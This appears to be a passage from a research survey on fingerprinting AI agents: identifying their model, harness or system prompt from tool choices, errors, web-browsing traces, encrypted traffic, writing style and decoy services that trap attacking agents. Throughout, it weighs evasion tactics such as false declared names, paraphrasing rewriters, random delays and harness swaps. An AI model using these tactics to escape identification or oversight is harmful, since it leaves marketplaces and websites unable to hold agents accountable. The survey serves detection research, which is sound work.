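The open-set test removed five models from the list of 25 and used all 30 questions. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of known models, CAPTA detected 89.9% of the unknown models and correctly identified 94.7% of the known ones. Raising the rejection rate to 10% increased detection of unknown models to 94.5% but reduced correct identification of known ones to 89.8%. These results look better than LIDAR's, but the models again answered directly rather than through agents, and the unknown models were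 selected at random rather than all being close relatives of known ones.

None of the agents refused the questions when the weather service came as an installed add-on. An agent that reached the service directly might first ask its user for permission. Yan and colleagues expect that some users will refuse or give misleading answers once such tests become common, and Marlow's operator would have an obvious reason to do so. The researchers suggest mixing in real CAPTCHAs to catch users who do this.

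### Choosing and repairing tool calls

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine which tool a model picks when several would do the same job. For example, the model receives the request "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm" and four tools called create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. The tools have identical descriptions and their order changes at random, so neither the descriptions nor the order should favour one tool.

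Like Model Equality Testing, AgentProv uses the MMD to test whether two sources behave alike, rather than picking a model from a list. But it compares how often the sources choose each tool instead of what they write. It does this for 20 requests, each repeated 50 times.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 36 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. With 1,000 choices per source, AgentProv found a difference in all 630 pairs of different models, and none when it compared a model with itself. With 100 choices per source, it distinguished 92% of the pairs using ten requests repeated ten times each, but 66% using 20 requests repeated five times each, so repeating requests helped more than varying them.

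The main advantage of tasks over text is that a hidden system prompt causes fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran five small models with three different system prompts and compared each run with the same model without a system prompt. Any reported difference was an error, because the weights hadn't changed. AgentProv made one error in 15 comparisons, an adapted version of LLMmap made three, and Model Equality Testing made ten. Even a system prompt of a single space caused Model Equality Testing to report a difference for three of the five models.

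Longer instructions of the kind a harness adds caused more errors. When Wang and colleagues told six models to follow an agent framework's rules for calling tools, AgentProv wrongly reported a difference for two models and Model Equality Testing for four. These rates are rough because so few models were tested, but the harness clearly affects which tool a model chooses.

AgentProv still separated all 66 pairs of 12 models after the researchers replaced every tool name with a random neutral string. This may be because models prefer some strings to others. Some of the separation may also come from failures to call any tool and badly formed calls, which AgentProv counts as outcomes. Attempts to make one model imitate another's choices succeeded only on requests that the imitator had trained on.

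AgentProv is closer to the marketplace's linking problem than LIDAR or CAPTA, because the marketplace could compare Marlow's stored choices with Tern's without a list of models. But the marketplace would need to offer both agents the same overlapping tools and collect many choices from each.

Errors, like choices, can identify a model. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) tell an agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool's input. Strict software rejects any malformed copy and returns an error message, and the agent tries again. The first error helps separate model families, because they divide text into tokens differently. It can't separate Llama-3-8B from Llama-3-70B, which divide text the same way.

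The way a model repairs its errors can help distinguish it from other models. In one example, the smaller of two models tended to cut the text short and run into a second error, while the larger more often rewrote the troublesome character in a form the software accepted. Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two only half the time from the first outcome, no better than guessing, but 93% of the time when they added the sequence of repairs. Across six models, accuracy was 96.0% with 50 strings and 92.8% with ten. The test was closed-set, and the six models are now old, with GPT-4o the only closed model.

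### What each study held fixed

The four methods' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept different parts of the agent constant.

| Method | Held fixed | Changed, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| LIDAR | The tasks, and the harness within each set of references | An instruction to hide the model's name; the presentation of the final answer |
| CAPTA | The questions and the order of the options | The agent software, the task, the temperature |
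| AgentProv | The requests and the available tools | The system prompt, the tools' names and descriptions, the precision of the weights |
| AgentTrace | The tools, the error handling and the rules for retrying | The system prompt, the temperature |

LIDAR and AgentTrace suit someone who already controls the harness and needs to check only the model. The marketplace does not control the harness, because Tern's operator chooses it and can change it without telling anyone. CAPTA's test with four agents is the closest to the marketplace's situation, although the operators in that test had nothing to hide.

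All four methods are meant to recognise the model, which Tern may share with many honest agents. None of the studies compared agents that different operators had built on the same model.

The harness effects that these researchers try to remove could therefore be useful to the marketplace. Oderinwale found that harnesses with fixed routines, such as Agentless, leave marks that identify them almost perfectly. If Marlow's operator had written an unusual harness and kept it, Tern might still resemble Marlow after a change of model. If the harness were off-the-shelf, Tern would share its marks with every other agent that uses it.

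## Experiments that only observe an agent's actions

The airline whose website Tern visits can see only what Tern does on its pages, and most websites and trading partners have similarly limited views of the agents they deal with. Such an observer doesn't need the agent's cooperation, and the agent has no sign that anyone is trying to identify it.

### What a web page records

A web page can contain a small program that records what a visitor does there. Researchers have long used such records to tell people from automated visitors. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether these records also reveal which model an agent runs on. They logged clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, each with its time in milliseconds, and ignored browser labels and network addresses.

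They ran 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and turns its decisions into clicks and keystrokes. The four "web environments" of the study were four sets of tasks on two live websites. Two sets had questions to answer from Wikipedia, and two had products to find on Amazon. Each model attempted each of the 1,050 tasks once. The record of one attempt is called a trace, and the researchers reduced every trace to 41 numbers, such as these:

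| Kind of behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|
| Timing | Time before the first action; average gap between clicks; how much the gaps vary |
| Scrolling | How far down the page the agent goes; how often it reverses |
| Clicking | How widely the clicks are spread; the share that land on links |
| Typing | The share of keys such as Enter and Backspace |
| Navigation | Actions per page; how often the agent goes back |

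One of the timing numbers measures whether the agent slows down during a session. If its actions average 4 seconds apart in the first half and 6 seconds apart in the second, the value is 1.5.

A classifier made of many small decision trees learned from half of the tasks, and the researchers tested it on another quarter. They report the results as F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

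For a given model, precision is the share of the traces attributed to it that it produced, and recall is the share of the traces it produced that the classifier attributed to it. Macro F1 is the average of the models' F1 scores.

The paper's best-known figure, "up to 96%", is the score for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia task sets, though the paper calls it a macro F1 in one place. The macro F1 for all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set, compared with about 7% for guessing. The lowest score for a single model was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on an Amazon set.

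How well an agent did the tasks had no clear connection with how recognisable it was. On one Wikipedia set, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and was recognised with an F1 of 69%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and was recognised with an F1 of 90%.

### How much data it needs

About a third of the training traces were enough to come close to the full score, which is around 50 per model for most of the task sets. The classifier also needs to watch an agent for a while before it can name the model:

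| Events seen | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27% |
| 50 | 56% |
| 100 | 72% |
| Whole trace | 75% |

Each key press counts as an event, so an agent that fills in a booking form could reach 100 in one visit.

The task gets harder as the number of candidate models grows. Macro F1 was about 97% with two models, but fell to between 74% and 78% with 14. A real website would face many more.

The classifier would also receive traces from models it wasn't trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed each model from the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier could flag that model's traces as unfamiliar. Most AUCs were above 0.60, which is only a little better than guessing, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four task sets, which means the classifier tended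 to rate its traces as more familiar than those of the models it had trained on.

### New tasks, new sites and altered timing

The scores above come from training and testing on the same kind of task. They fall a long way when the task or the site changes:

| Training traces | Test traces | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia task set | The other Wikipedia set | 41% or 50% |
| One Amazon task set | The other Amazon set | 53% or 56% |
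| Both sets from one site | Either set from that site | 71% to 81% |
| Wikipedia | Amazon | 30% |
| Amazon | Wikipedia | 26% |

An airline would therefore have to build its own collection, covering the various things agents do on its site. Even then, a fingerprint can fail on a different batch of sessions from the same site. The classifier identified Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 of 91% on one Wikipedia set and 97% on the other, but less than 2% when it was trained on one set and tested on the other. Both sets used the same harness, so the classifier must have relied on something else that differed between them, possibly the kind of question or the speed of the server.

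The most informative numbers were about timing, so the classifier might have been recognising the server software instead of the model. To check this, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open-weight models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program scored 83% or 84% on the other, where guessing would give 33%. Without the timing numbers, it still scored at least 70%. The researchers did not vary the servers' chips or location, and either could change the timing.

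Random delays between actions made a classifier trained on ordinary traces much less accurate. After retraining on delayed traces, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where agents clicked and which keys they used. Telling four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure lowered macro F1 from 92% to 44%, but retraining on traces made under the new instructions raised it to 96%.

Retraining helps only if the observer has labelled traces made under the same conditions as the new ones. The airline may have many labelled traces from Marlow, but if the operator rewrote the system prompt before launching Tern, the airline has none made under the new prompt.

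### A change of harness

Changing the harness reduced identification performance more than anything else in the study. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with six models in a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. Training and testing in the same harness gave a macro F1 of 80% to 83%. Training in one and testing in the other gave 10% to 21%, compared with 17% for guessing among six models. Training on traces from both harnesses brought the score back to between 74% and 81%.

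Studies of coding agents help to explain this. They use full logs of an agent's actions, called trajectories, which contain more information than a website receives. Oderinwale compared ten agents and found that Claude 3.5 works very differently in SWE-agent and Agentless. Oderinwale also looked for pairs of consecutive actions that set each agent apart. In Agentless, Claude 3.5's most distinctive pair was running one test straight after another, which it did 12.5 times as often as a baseline. In SWE-agent, its most distinctive pair was running a test and then editing, at only 2.5 times the baseline.

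The three most distinctive pairs in the study belonged to the three agents that did not use SWE-agent. Each of those agents had its own harness, so a classifier could name the agent by recognising the harness, which would inflate the study's 85.7% accuracy. According to the abstract of Oderinwale's first version, the figure controls for leakage across tasks, which is a separate problem. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) identifies the same harness problem in earlier research. One study compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness with DeepSeek-V3 in the Prometheus harness, so its results cannot show whether the model or the harness caused the differences.

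*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) separates the effect of the model from that of the harness. It ran two trained variants of a model in four harnesses, sorted every step into categories such as searching, editing and testing, and compared the proportions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence between two harnesses running the same variant was 0.17 to 0.35. Between the two variants in the same harness, it was never more than 0.0029, at least 59 times smaller. Someone who saw only the mix of actions would therefore easily notice a new harness but could completely miss a change in training. Unrelated models would presumably differ more than these two variants did.

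Failures follow a similar pattern. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, 300 trials in all, and found that each harness had its own typical ways of failing, whichever model it ran. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs by 117 models, also reports that the harness systematically changes how agents explore, edit and check their work.

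The model's own habits don't disappear, though. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) finds that models with the same success rate can take different routes to a solution. In LIDAR, the test with coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found ten groups of features that were highly informative in both harnesses they examined. But each action reflects the model and the harness together, and a website can't separate their effects without examples from that harness.

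### Patterns in encrypted traffic

An observer on the network sees even less than a website does. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who can monitor the connection between a user and an agent, such as an internet provider. Encryption hides the messages, but not the size or timing of the data packets.

Agents that use tools leave more varied traffic patterns than a plain chatbot. In one of the study's examples, an agent that generates pictures sends a description, then nothing for a while, then a large burst of data. An agent that draws diagrams sends the layout, then sends nothing while an outside service draws the diagram. The researchers' system, AgentPrint, divides a connection into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and gives the counts to a neural network.

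AgentPrint identified, from a user's traffic, which of 50 agent applications the user was talking to, with a macro F1 of 87%. When the traffic could also come from agents that were not on the list, the median F1 for the listed agents stayed above 80%. The researchers wrote requests to make each agent use its main function, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question looks much like any chatbot. Ordinary use could be harder to classify, since it may include such requests.

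Zhang and colleagues present this as a privacy risk because the agents someone uses can suggest their occupation. In a trial with 49 people, the right occupational category was among the top three guesses 69% of the time.

AgentPrint's weakness for recognising Tern is that it identifies applications, and applications with different functions produce different traffic. Marlow and Tern may well produce similar traffic because both rebook flights, but an honest competitor that rebooks flights could too. The study did not test many agents built for the same job.

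### Decoys that ask for a written record

Prose contains much more information about a model than clicks do, but website visitors don't normally write much. The decoy services of Pasquini and colleagues therefore make an intruding agent write something before it receives the passwords or keys it is looking for. Pasquini and colleagues call them shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which a person's pronunciation of one word revealed where they came from.

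One decoy imitates a server that holds access keys for electricity substations. The agent has to name its model to connect, then write an entry for the operators' log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the work. The decoy rejects any text that is shorter than 80 characters or that it has already received. Another decoy imitates an office that approves changes, and requires four pieces of writing.

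The name that an agent declares and the way it writes are separate kinds of evidence. An agent can state any name, but it still has to choose its words, and Pasquini and colleagues compare those choices as follows:

1. Collect all the free text that the agent wrote, leaving out identifiers and fixed values.
2. Break the words into runs of two to five characters. "Rota", for example, contains "ro", "ot", "ta", "rot", "ota" and "rota".
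3. Give each run a weight that is high if it is frequent in this text and rare in texts generally.
4. Average the weights over the agent's texts, and compare the result with the stored average for each known model.

The comparison is a cosine similarity:

score = cos(f − μ, T − μ)

Here f is the new agent's average, T is a known model's average, and μ is the average over all the stored examples. Every model writes "deploy" and "rollback" in a record of this kind, and these shared words would make all the scores high if μ were not subtracted. The agent gets the name of the model with the highest score.

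The researchers had 15 models attack the decoys in several harnesses, with seven kinds of task. The results for the two decoys that collect writing were:

| Evidence | Substation server | Change office |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only, familiar harness and task | 45% | 54% |
| Writing only, new harness | 41% | 51% |
| Writing only, new task | 36% | 54% |
| Declared name, or writing if there is no valid name | 90% to 91% | 92% |

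The combined accuracy of 90% to 92% comes mostly from agents that gave their true name when a form required it. Including the agents' writing raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points. Writing alone is enough to identify the right model about half the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

Writing held up much better than browser traces when the harness changed, losing three or four points instead of nearly everything. This is probably because a harness shapes how clicks reach a page but passes on the model's sentences mostly unchanged. Shell commands may also be useful evidence. Trace, a study that Pasquini and colleagues cite, identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands an attacking agent typed, but it tested only seven models in one scenario.

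### Agents told to give a false name

The combined method failed when Pasquini and colleagues told six models to declare a false name. It accepted any valid name, so it did no better than the declarations alone. Identification based on writing remained almost as accurate, with the right model identified in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction.

These figures are well above the 54% for writing in the main test, and it isn't clear why. The experiment used only one decoy, one task and six of the models, so the small drop is more informative than the 77%.

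The researchers then changed the rule to accept a declared name only if they had writing samples from that model, and otherwise to rely on the agent's writing. Accuracy rose from 8% to 79% when agents were instructed to give false names, and stayed at 100% when they weren't. All three false names belonged to models outside the list of 15, so the result doesn't extend to false names on the list.

An airline could collect some writing by adding a box to its booking page that asks why a booking is being changed. The answers would be much shorter than the records in these decoys, and most would probably say that the customer's plans had changed.

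### Working out the harness

Since the harness matters so much to the other evidence, an observer would benefit from identifying it first. Pasquini and colleagues built another decoy to do this without asking the agent anything. It poses as a system for updating a group of computers, and its log contains three credentials, any one of which will let the agent continue. Harnesses differ in which of these they partly hide from the model:

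| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Two-part token | Hidden | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Three-part token | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | Shown |

An agent that uses the complete three-part token can't be running in Hermes Agent or OpenClaw. To tell the other two harnesses apart, the decoy waits 150 seconds before answering one request, which tests the harness's time limit for slow commands. The decoy also checks whether the agent sends several requests at once or one after another. These observations identify the harness by elimination.

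The method identified the right harness in 92% of runs. The clearest observations were enough to decide 44% of runs, all correctly. Another 47% depended on weaker clues, such as the order of requests, which the model can also influence. Three of the six errors came from sessions too short to contain any usable clues. The test covered only four harnesses, and Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5.

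A normal website can't leave passwords where visitors can find them, but it could serve one page slowly and measure how long the agent waits before giving up.

### What the airline could conclude about Tern

If the airline knew Tern's harness, it could compare Tern's clicks and timings only with traces from that harness. Suppose it sees 5,000 new agents, all in harnesses it has on record and spread evenly over 14 models, and its classifier's precision and recall are both 75%. About 357 of the agents run on Marlow's model. The classifier would correctly flag 268 of those and wrongly flag 89 others. If Tern still runs on Marlow's model, the classifier has a 75% chance of flagging it, but it would also flag hundreds of agents that have nothing to do with Marlow.

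Passive evidence can show that Tern behaves like Marlow's combination of model and harness. The airline could use that to decide which newcomers to investigate further, but not to refuse Tern's bookings. As with the tests that set tasks, nobody has measured how often an honest agent with the same model and harness would look just like Marlow.

If the operator moved Tern to a harness that the airline had never recorded, the list would be little better than one drawn at random. The classifier would still name a model for every visitor, so the airline would need other evidence to discover that the names had become unreliable.

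## Experiments on writing style

The airline has only a record of clicks, but Tern's customers have its messages. The marketplace could keep those messages and compare them with the ones Marlow sent before the delisting, without testing Tern or asking it odd questions. When decoy services collected written records from attacking agents, the right model could be identified from the writing alone about half the time. Classifiers do much better with chat replies, which are usually longer than those records.

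### The habits that give a model away

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart, with 59.8% accuracy across four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

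To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed parts of each answer and trained a new classifier on the remainder:

| What the classifier received | Right model out of five |
|---|---|
| The whole answer | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as bold text, headings and lists | 73.1% |
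| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice provides most of the evidence. Accuracy in identifying the model stayed close to 90% even when the words were shuffled. Even very common words help, because Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. Linking phrases also differ between models. "Such as", "certainly" and "overall" were typical of GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" of Claude. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy.

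Sampling settings are hard to identify from ordinary answers. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart answers that a single model gave at five different temperatures, and succeeded 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The 97.1% comes from a closed-set test. Sun and colleagues also trained the classifier with one model at a time left out, then tested it on that model's answers. When they left out Grok-2, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to GPT-4o. Someone using the classifier could easily take such a consistent result as confirmation that the model was GPT-4o.

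### Rewriting, translation and summary

An operator could have a second model reword everything the agent writes. Sun and colleagues had another model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers in their collection. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese, and 58.1% after each answer was summarised in one paragraph.

Translation replaces every English word, so the differences that remain between models' texts must lie in something other than vocabulary. Models differ in what they include and how much detail they give. GPT-4o, for example, tended to explain at length, while Claude kept to the main points. Summarising a text removes much of this difference.

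In one respect, these figures make the classifiers look better than they would in practice, because Sun and colleagues trained each one on text rewritten in the same way. To do the same, the marketplace would have to guess that Tern used a rewriter, find a similar one, and run Marlow's original messages through it.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, repeated this kind of test on eight newer models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Their classifier combined measures of layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning. It correctly named the model behind 81% of the original answers and 72% of fully paraphrased ones. When they also cut the opening and closing words of the paraphrases and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

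Their scores are lower than Sun and colleagues' from the start. They had three more models to separate, a simpler classifier, and about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000. Their results also confirm that style separates model families much better than versions within a family. The classifier could tell whether an answer came from Llama-3.1-70B or its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

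*Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study that used leading models as detectors, found a similar pattern. It measured the distance between writing styles and found that every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own company, in every kind of text tested. The closer a writer's style was to Claude's by this measure, the more of that writer's texts the detectors mistook for Claude's.

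### 240 agents and one interviewer

Even if the marketplace knew Tern's model family, it would still have hundreds of candidates. White and colleagues come closer to the marketplace's problem, because they also try to tell whether two conversations came from the same agent when they haven't seen that agent before.

They built 240 agents by combining six base models with 40 system prompts. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-4B-Instruct, all small or fairly old by the standards of 2026. A "detective" agent, also running on Qwen-4B-Instruct, then held about 1,000 conversations with each agent, producing about 240,000 transcripts.

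The detective behaved like an ordinary customer or acquaintance, because a person watching the other agent might notice strange test questions. It worked from 70 situations, such as booking a flight, cancelling a gym membership or persuading a friend to join a charity run. It used the same situations with every agent so that differences in subject matter would not be mistaken for differences between agents. White and colleagues used only the tested agent's side of each conversation.

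GPT-5.2 wrote the first 20 system prompts. Each uses four or five sentences to describe a manner, such as concise, cheerful, diplomatic or playful. White and colleagues then took five of these prompts and made four variants of each, for a total of 40 prompts. The four variants were one that kept only the first and last sentences, two paraphrases, and a summary of at most two sentences.

Unlike the test prompts, real operators' prompts usually contain a job, company rules and facts about a product. White and colleagues suggest that real prompts may vary more than the ones they tested and so be easier to tell apart. Even if that is true in general, it could be false of two competitors in the same trade. Two honest flight-rebooking firms, for example, would probably both ask for a polite, efficient manner.

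### Naming the model and the system prompt

Identification is the easier of White and colleagues' two tasks. Their classifier uses words, short runs of characters, and measures such as sentence length and commas per 100 words. It identified the right base model out of six for 98% of conversations, whatever the system prompt. The hardest pair to tell apart was GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, but the classifier mistook only 5% of the smaller model's conversations for the larger one's.

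Identifying the system prompt was much harder, and accuracy depended on the base model. When choosing between two prompts, the classifier was right 97% of the time on average for GPT-4.1-nano and 78% for GPT-OSS-20B. When choosing among all 20 original prompts, its best accuracy was 63%, on GPT-4o-mini. On Llama and the two GPT-OSS models it was about 21%, compared with 5% for guessing. Some models change their style far more than others when the system prompt asks for it.

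White and colleagues trained classifiers to separate conversations under an original prompt from conversations under one of its variants. Accuracy was nearly 99% when the variant was a summary, but below 80% when it was a paraphrase or only the first and last sentences of the original. Guessing would give 50%. So the agent's writing often stays similar when the operator rewords the instructions, but summarising them can change it a lot. One original prompt has five sentences and tells the agent to speak "like a thoughtful and approachable person". Its summary has two brisk commands, which may well make the agent answer more briskly.

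### Linking two conversations

Identifying a system prompt requires about 1,000 labelled conversations under that prompt. Nobody will have those for a scammer's private script, so White and colleagues trained a different kind of model for linking. It takes two conversations and estimates the probability that they came from the same agent. They trained it on pairs of conversations under 15 of the original prompts and tested it on pairs under the other five.

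In the main test, the two conversations in a pair always had the same topic and base model, so recognising either could not help the linker. Half of the pairs also had the same system prompt.

It reached an AUC of 0.77. A method that converts each conversation into numbers separately and then compares them scored 0.75. Counting shared words scored 0.59, and an adapted version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.60. Model Equality Testing needs repeated answers, which a covert conversation doesn't provide.

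The linker uses only the first three turns because its input is limited to 512 tokens. On GPT-4.1-nano, its AUC was 0.87 with three turns, 0.82 with two and 0.69 with one. In 24-turn conversations, AUC fell from 0.86 for stretches from the first six turns to 0.77 for later stretches. The marketplace would do best to compare how Marlow and Tern open their conversations with customers.

Several other changes had little effect. Testing on topics absent from the training data lowered the score by 0.02, as did removing the punctuation. Running the detective on a different model lowered it by 0.03.

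### Why more conversations help

The marketplace would normally have many conversations with each agent. White and colleagues paired conversations from two agents, had the linker judge each pair, and counted the verdicts of "same agent" as votes. This table uses thresholds that they chose to keep false acceptances below 10%:

| Pairs of conversations | AUC | False acceptances | True matches found |
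|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 9.5% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 3.9% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 5.1% | 55.8% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 7.3% | 76.1% |

A single verdict is unreliable because any one conversation can be unusual. At its ordinary threshold, the linker labels 75% of true pairs and about 39% of false pairs "same". If every verdict were an independent draw at one of those rates, the share of "same" verdicts over 50 pairs would be about 75% for a true match and 39% for a false one, give or take six or seven points, and the two groups would hardly ever overlap.

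In that case the AUC would be almost 1, but it is 0.94 because of false acceptances. When a simple majority of the votes decides, going from one pair to 50 raises the share of true matches found from 75% to 99%, much as the calculation predicts. But false acceptances, which should fall below 10%, stay at about 41%. Some different configurations evidently write so alike that most comparisons between them come out as "same". Using more conversations doesn't fix this, because it only averages out the chance variation in each one. The most likely source is the models that barely respond to their system prompts.

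A stricter threshold partly solves this problem. Requiring at least 36 of the 50 votes to be "same" lowers false acceptances to 7.3%, but misses about a quarter of the true matches. If 300 honest agents ran on Marlow's base model and differed from one another as much as White and colleagues' agents did, the marketplace would wrongly link about 22 of them to Marlow. It would have a 76% chance of linking Tern to Marlow, provided that Tern still had Marlow's system prompt.

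### The paraphrase test

White and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every reply from the agent, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts, and ran the linker on the rewritten replies. They report the result only for agents running on GPT-4.1-nano, where the AUC fell by 0.10, from about 0.87 to about 0.77. With ten pairs of conversations, the AUC after rewriting rose to 0.94.

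They conclude that the linker relies mostly on content and tone, which a rewriter told to preserve the meaning will largely leave unchanged. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that their signal survived translation.

But GPT-4.1-nano is an easy case. It follows its system prompt closely, and the AUC across all six models is only 0.77 before any rewriting. If rewriting also lowered the AUC by 0.10 for the other models, a single pair of conversations would provide very little evidence. Both conversations in each pair also seem to have gone through the rewriter. Marlow's operator might add a rewriter only when launching Tern, and the marketplace would then be comparing Marlow's unaltered messages with Tern's reworded ones. A rewriter that deliberately imitated another model's style would make recognition even harder.

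### Airline assistants and suspected scammers

White and colleagues tested the linker's task outside the laboratory twice. They first collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chat assistants. Each conversation had eight customer messages and eight replies. The AUC for deciding whether two conversations came from the same assistant was 0.867 with one pair and 0.927 with 50.

Each airline's name was replaced with "the airline" throughout, because an assistant that mentions its employer is easy to recognise. Destinations, airport codes, flight prefixes, countries and currencies were disguised for a further analysis. Baggage or refund rules could still identify an airline, because each airline has its own and its assistant has to state them.

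The 0.927 also rests on less evidence than it appears to. Fifty pairs of conversations with the same assistant would need 100 conversations, but each assistant has only 50, so some must appear more than once. The pairs also cover only 15 combinations of assistants, five that match an assistant with itself and ten that match two different assistants. White and colleagues warn against treating the pairs as independent observations.

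The other field test used 411 conversations with suspected scammers, mostly on Bluesky, with some from Truth Social and WhatsApp. The true matches were 471 pairs of conversations with the same identity. The researchers created false matches by swapping partners among those pairs, always within one platform. Every conversation therefore appears equally often in true and false matches, so a linker can't succeed by recognising a platform or an unusual conversation.

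Scammers often paste the same message to many victims, and a simple text search can find these repeats. The researchers removed any message that appeared in both conversations of a pair, word for word or nearly so. This removed 3,734 messages from 942 pairs, or about four per pair. Their introduction gives an AUC of 0.87 for the scammers, but their results give 0.81 with the repeated messages removed. The lower figure is the better measure of recognition by style. A repeated script would still be excellent evidence for the marketplace, which should look for one before training any classifier.

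This test shows less clearly than the laboratory tests what the linker recognised, because nobody outside a scam can confirm which model or system prompt is behind an identity, and some of the scammers may have been people.

### What counted as the same agent

Some evidence also comes from agents with many different operators. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) trained a classifier to pick the author of a post from 50 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found individual agents far easier to identify than human users, even with the same number of posts from each author. Agents write more regularly, and the length of a Moltbook author's posts varied 36% less than a human author's, perhaps because system prompts and settings stay fixed.

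That result doesn't mean that every agent has a recognisable style, because most of the Moltbook authors wrote alike and the classifier could exploit a smaller number with extreme habits. A classifier that uses words can also pick up an author's favourite topics. If Marlow and Tern both wrote in the common style, they would match many honest agents in style, and both would write about flights.

The tests in this section all answer the question "is this the same one?", but they mean different things by it:

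| Test | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, five models | Same model version | Another company's model |
| White and colleagues, identification | Same base model, any system prompt | Another base model |
| White and colleagues, linking | Same base model and system prompt | Same base model, another system prompt |
| White and colleagues, airlines | Same airline's assistant | Another airline's assistant |
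| White and colleagues, scammers | Same identity | Another identity on the same platform |
| *Social Simulacra in the Wild* | Same account | Another account |

No operator in these experiments rewrites an agent's instructions and sends the agent back under a new name. As with FLIPS, a match between Marlow and a Tern with a reworded prompt would help the marketplace, but it would count as a false acceptance in White and colleagues' linking test.

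It is not known whether the linker would make that useful mistake. White and colleagues tried near-identical prompts only in the identification task, where the classifier had plenty of examples of both versions. Their collection already contains conversations under five original prompts and four variants of each, so they could test this without recording more. They would need new prompts to learn how often the linker confuses two operators' prompts for the same job, because the existing prompts all describe a manner rather than a job.

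## Experiments on fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

If Marlow ran on an open-weight model, its operator can alter the model as well as the system prompt before bringing the agent back as Tern. Developers often alter models for honest reasons, such as making them better at customer service or cheaper to run. Comparing weights usually still reveals the parent model, but the marketplace can see only Tern's answers. How much those answers reveal depends on how the operator altered the model. Light fine-tuning uses a modest set of examples and often adds a few new weights (an adapter) while leaving the existing ones unchanged. Heavy fine-tuning continues the training on far more text and can change all the weights. An operator can also use a merged, quantised or distilled model.

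Liu and colleagues distinguish ordinary changes like these from deliberate attempts to remove or forge a fingerprint. Most tests of whether one model descends from another cover only ordinary changes.

### LeaFBench

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, which tests many fingerprints on the same altered models. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which presents the ZeroPrint fingerprint, LeaFBench starts from seven base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, with 1.1 to 14 billion weights each. Fine-tuning, merging, distillation, new system prompts, retrieved documents and other changes bring the total to 149 model instances.

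*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods on LeaFBench, using some of its own scores and some from the ZeroPrint paper. The last column shows the share of related models that each method identifies while wrongly accepting at most 1% of unrelated ones.

| Method | What it uses | AUC | Related models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal representations | 0.90 | 63% |
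| LLM DNA | Answers, with a trained classifier | 0.81 | 29% |
| SetPrint | How answers change when the question changes | 0.78 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | How answers change when the question changes | 0.72 | 32% to 37% |
| Model Equality Testing | Distance between two sets of answers | 0.66 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Eight questions, with a trained classifier | 0.63 | 25% |
| Sentence Embedding Fingerprinting | Similarity of answers | 0.58 | 28% |

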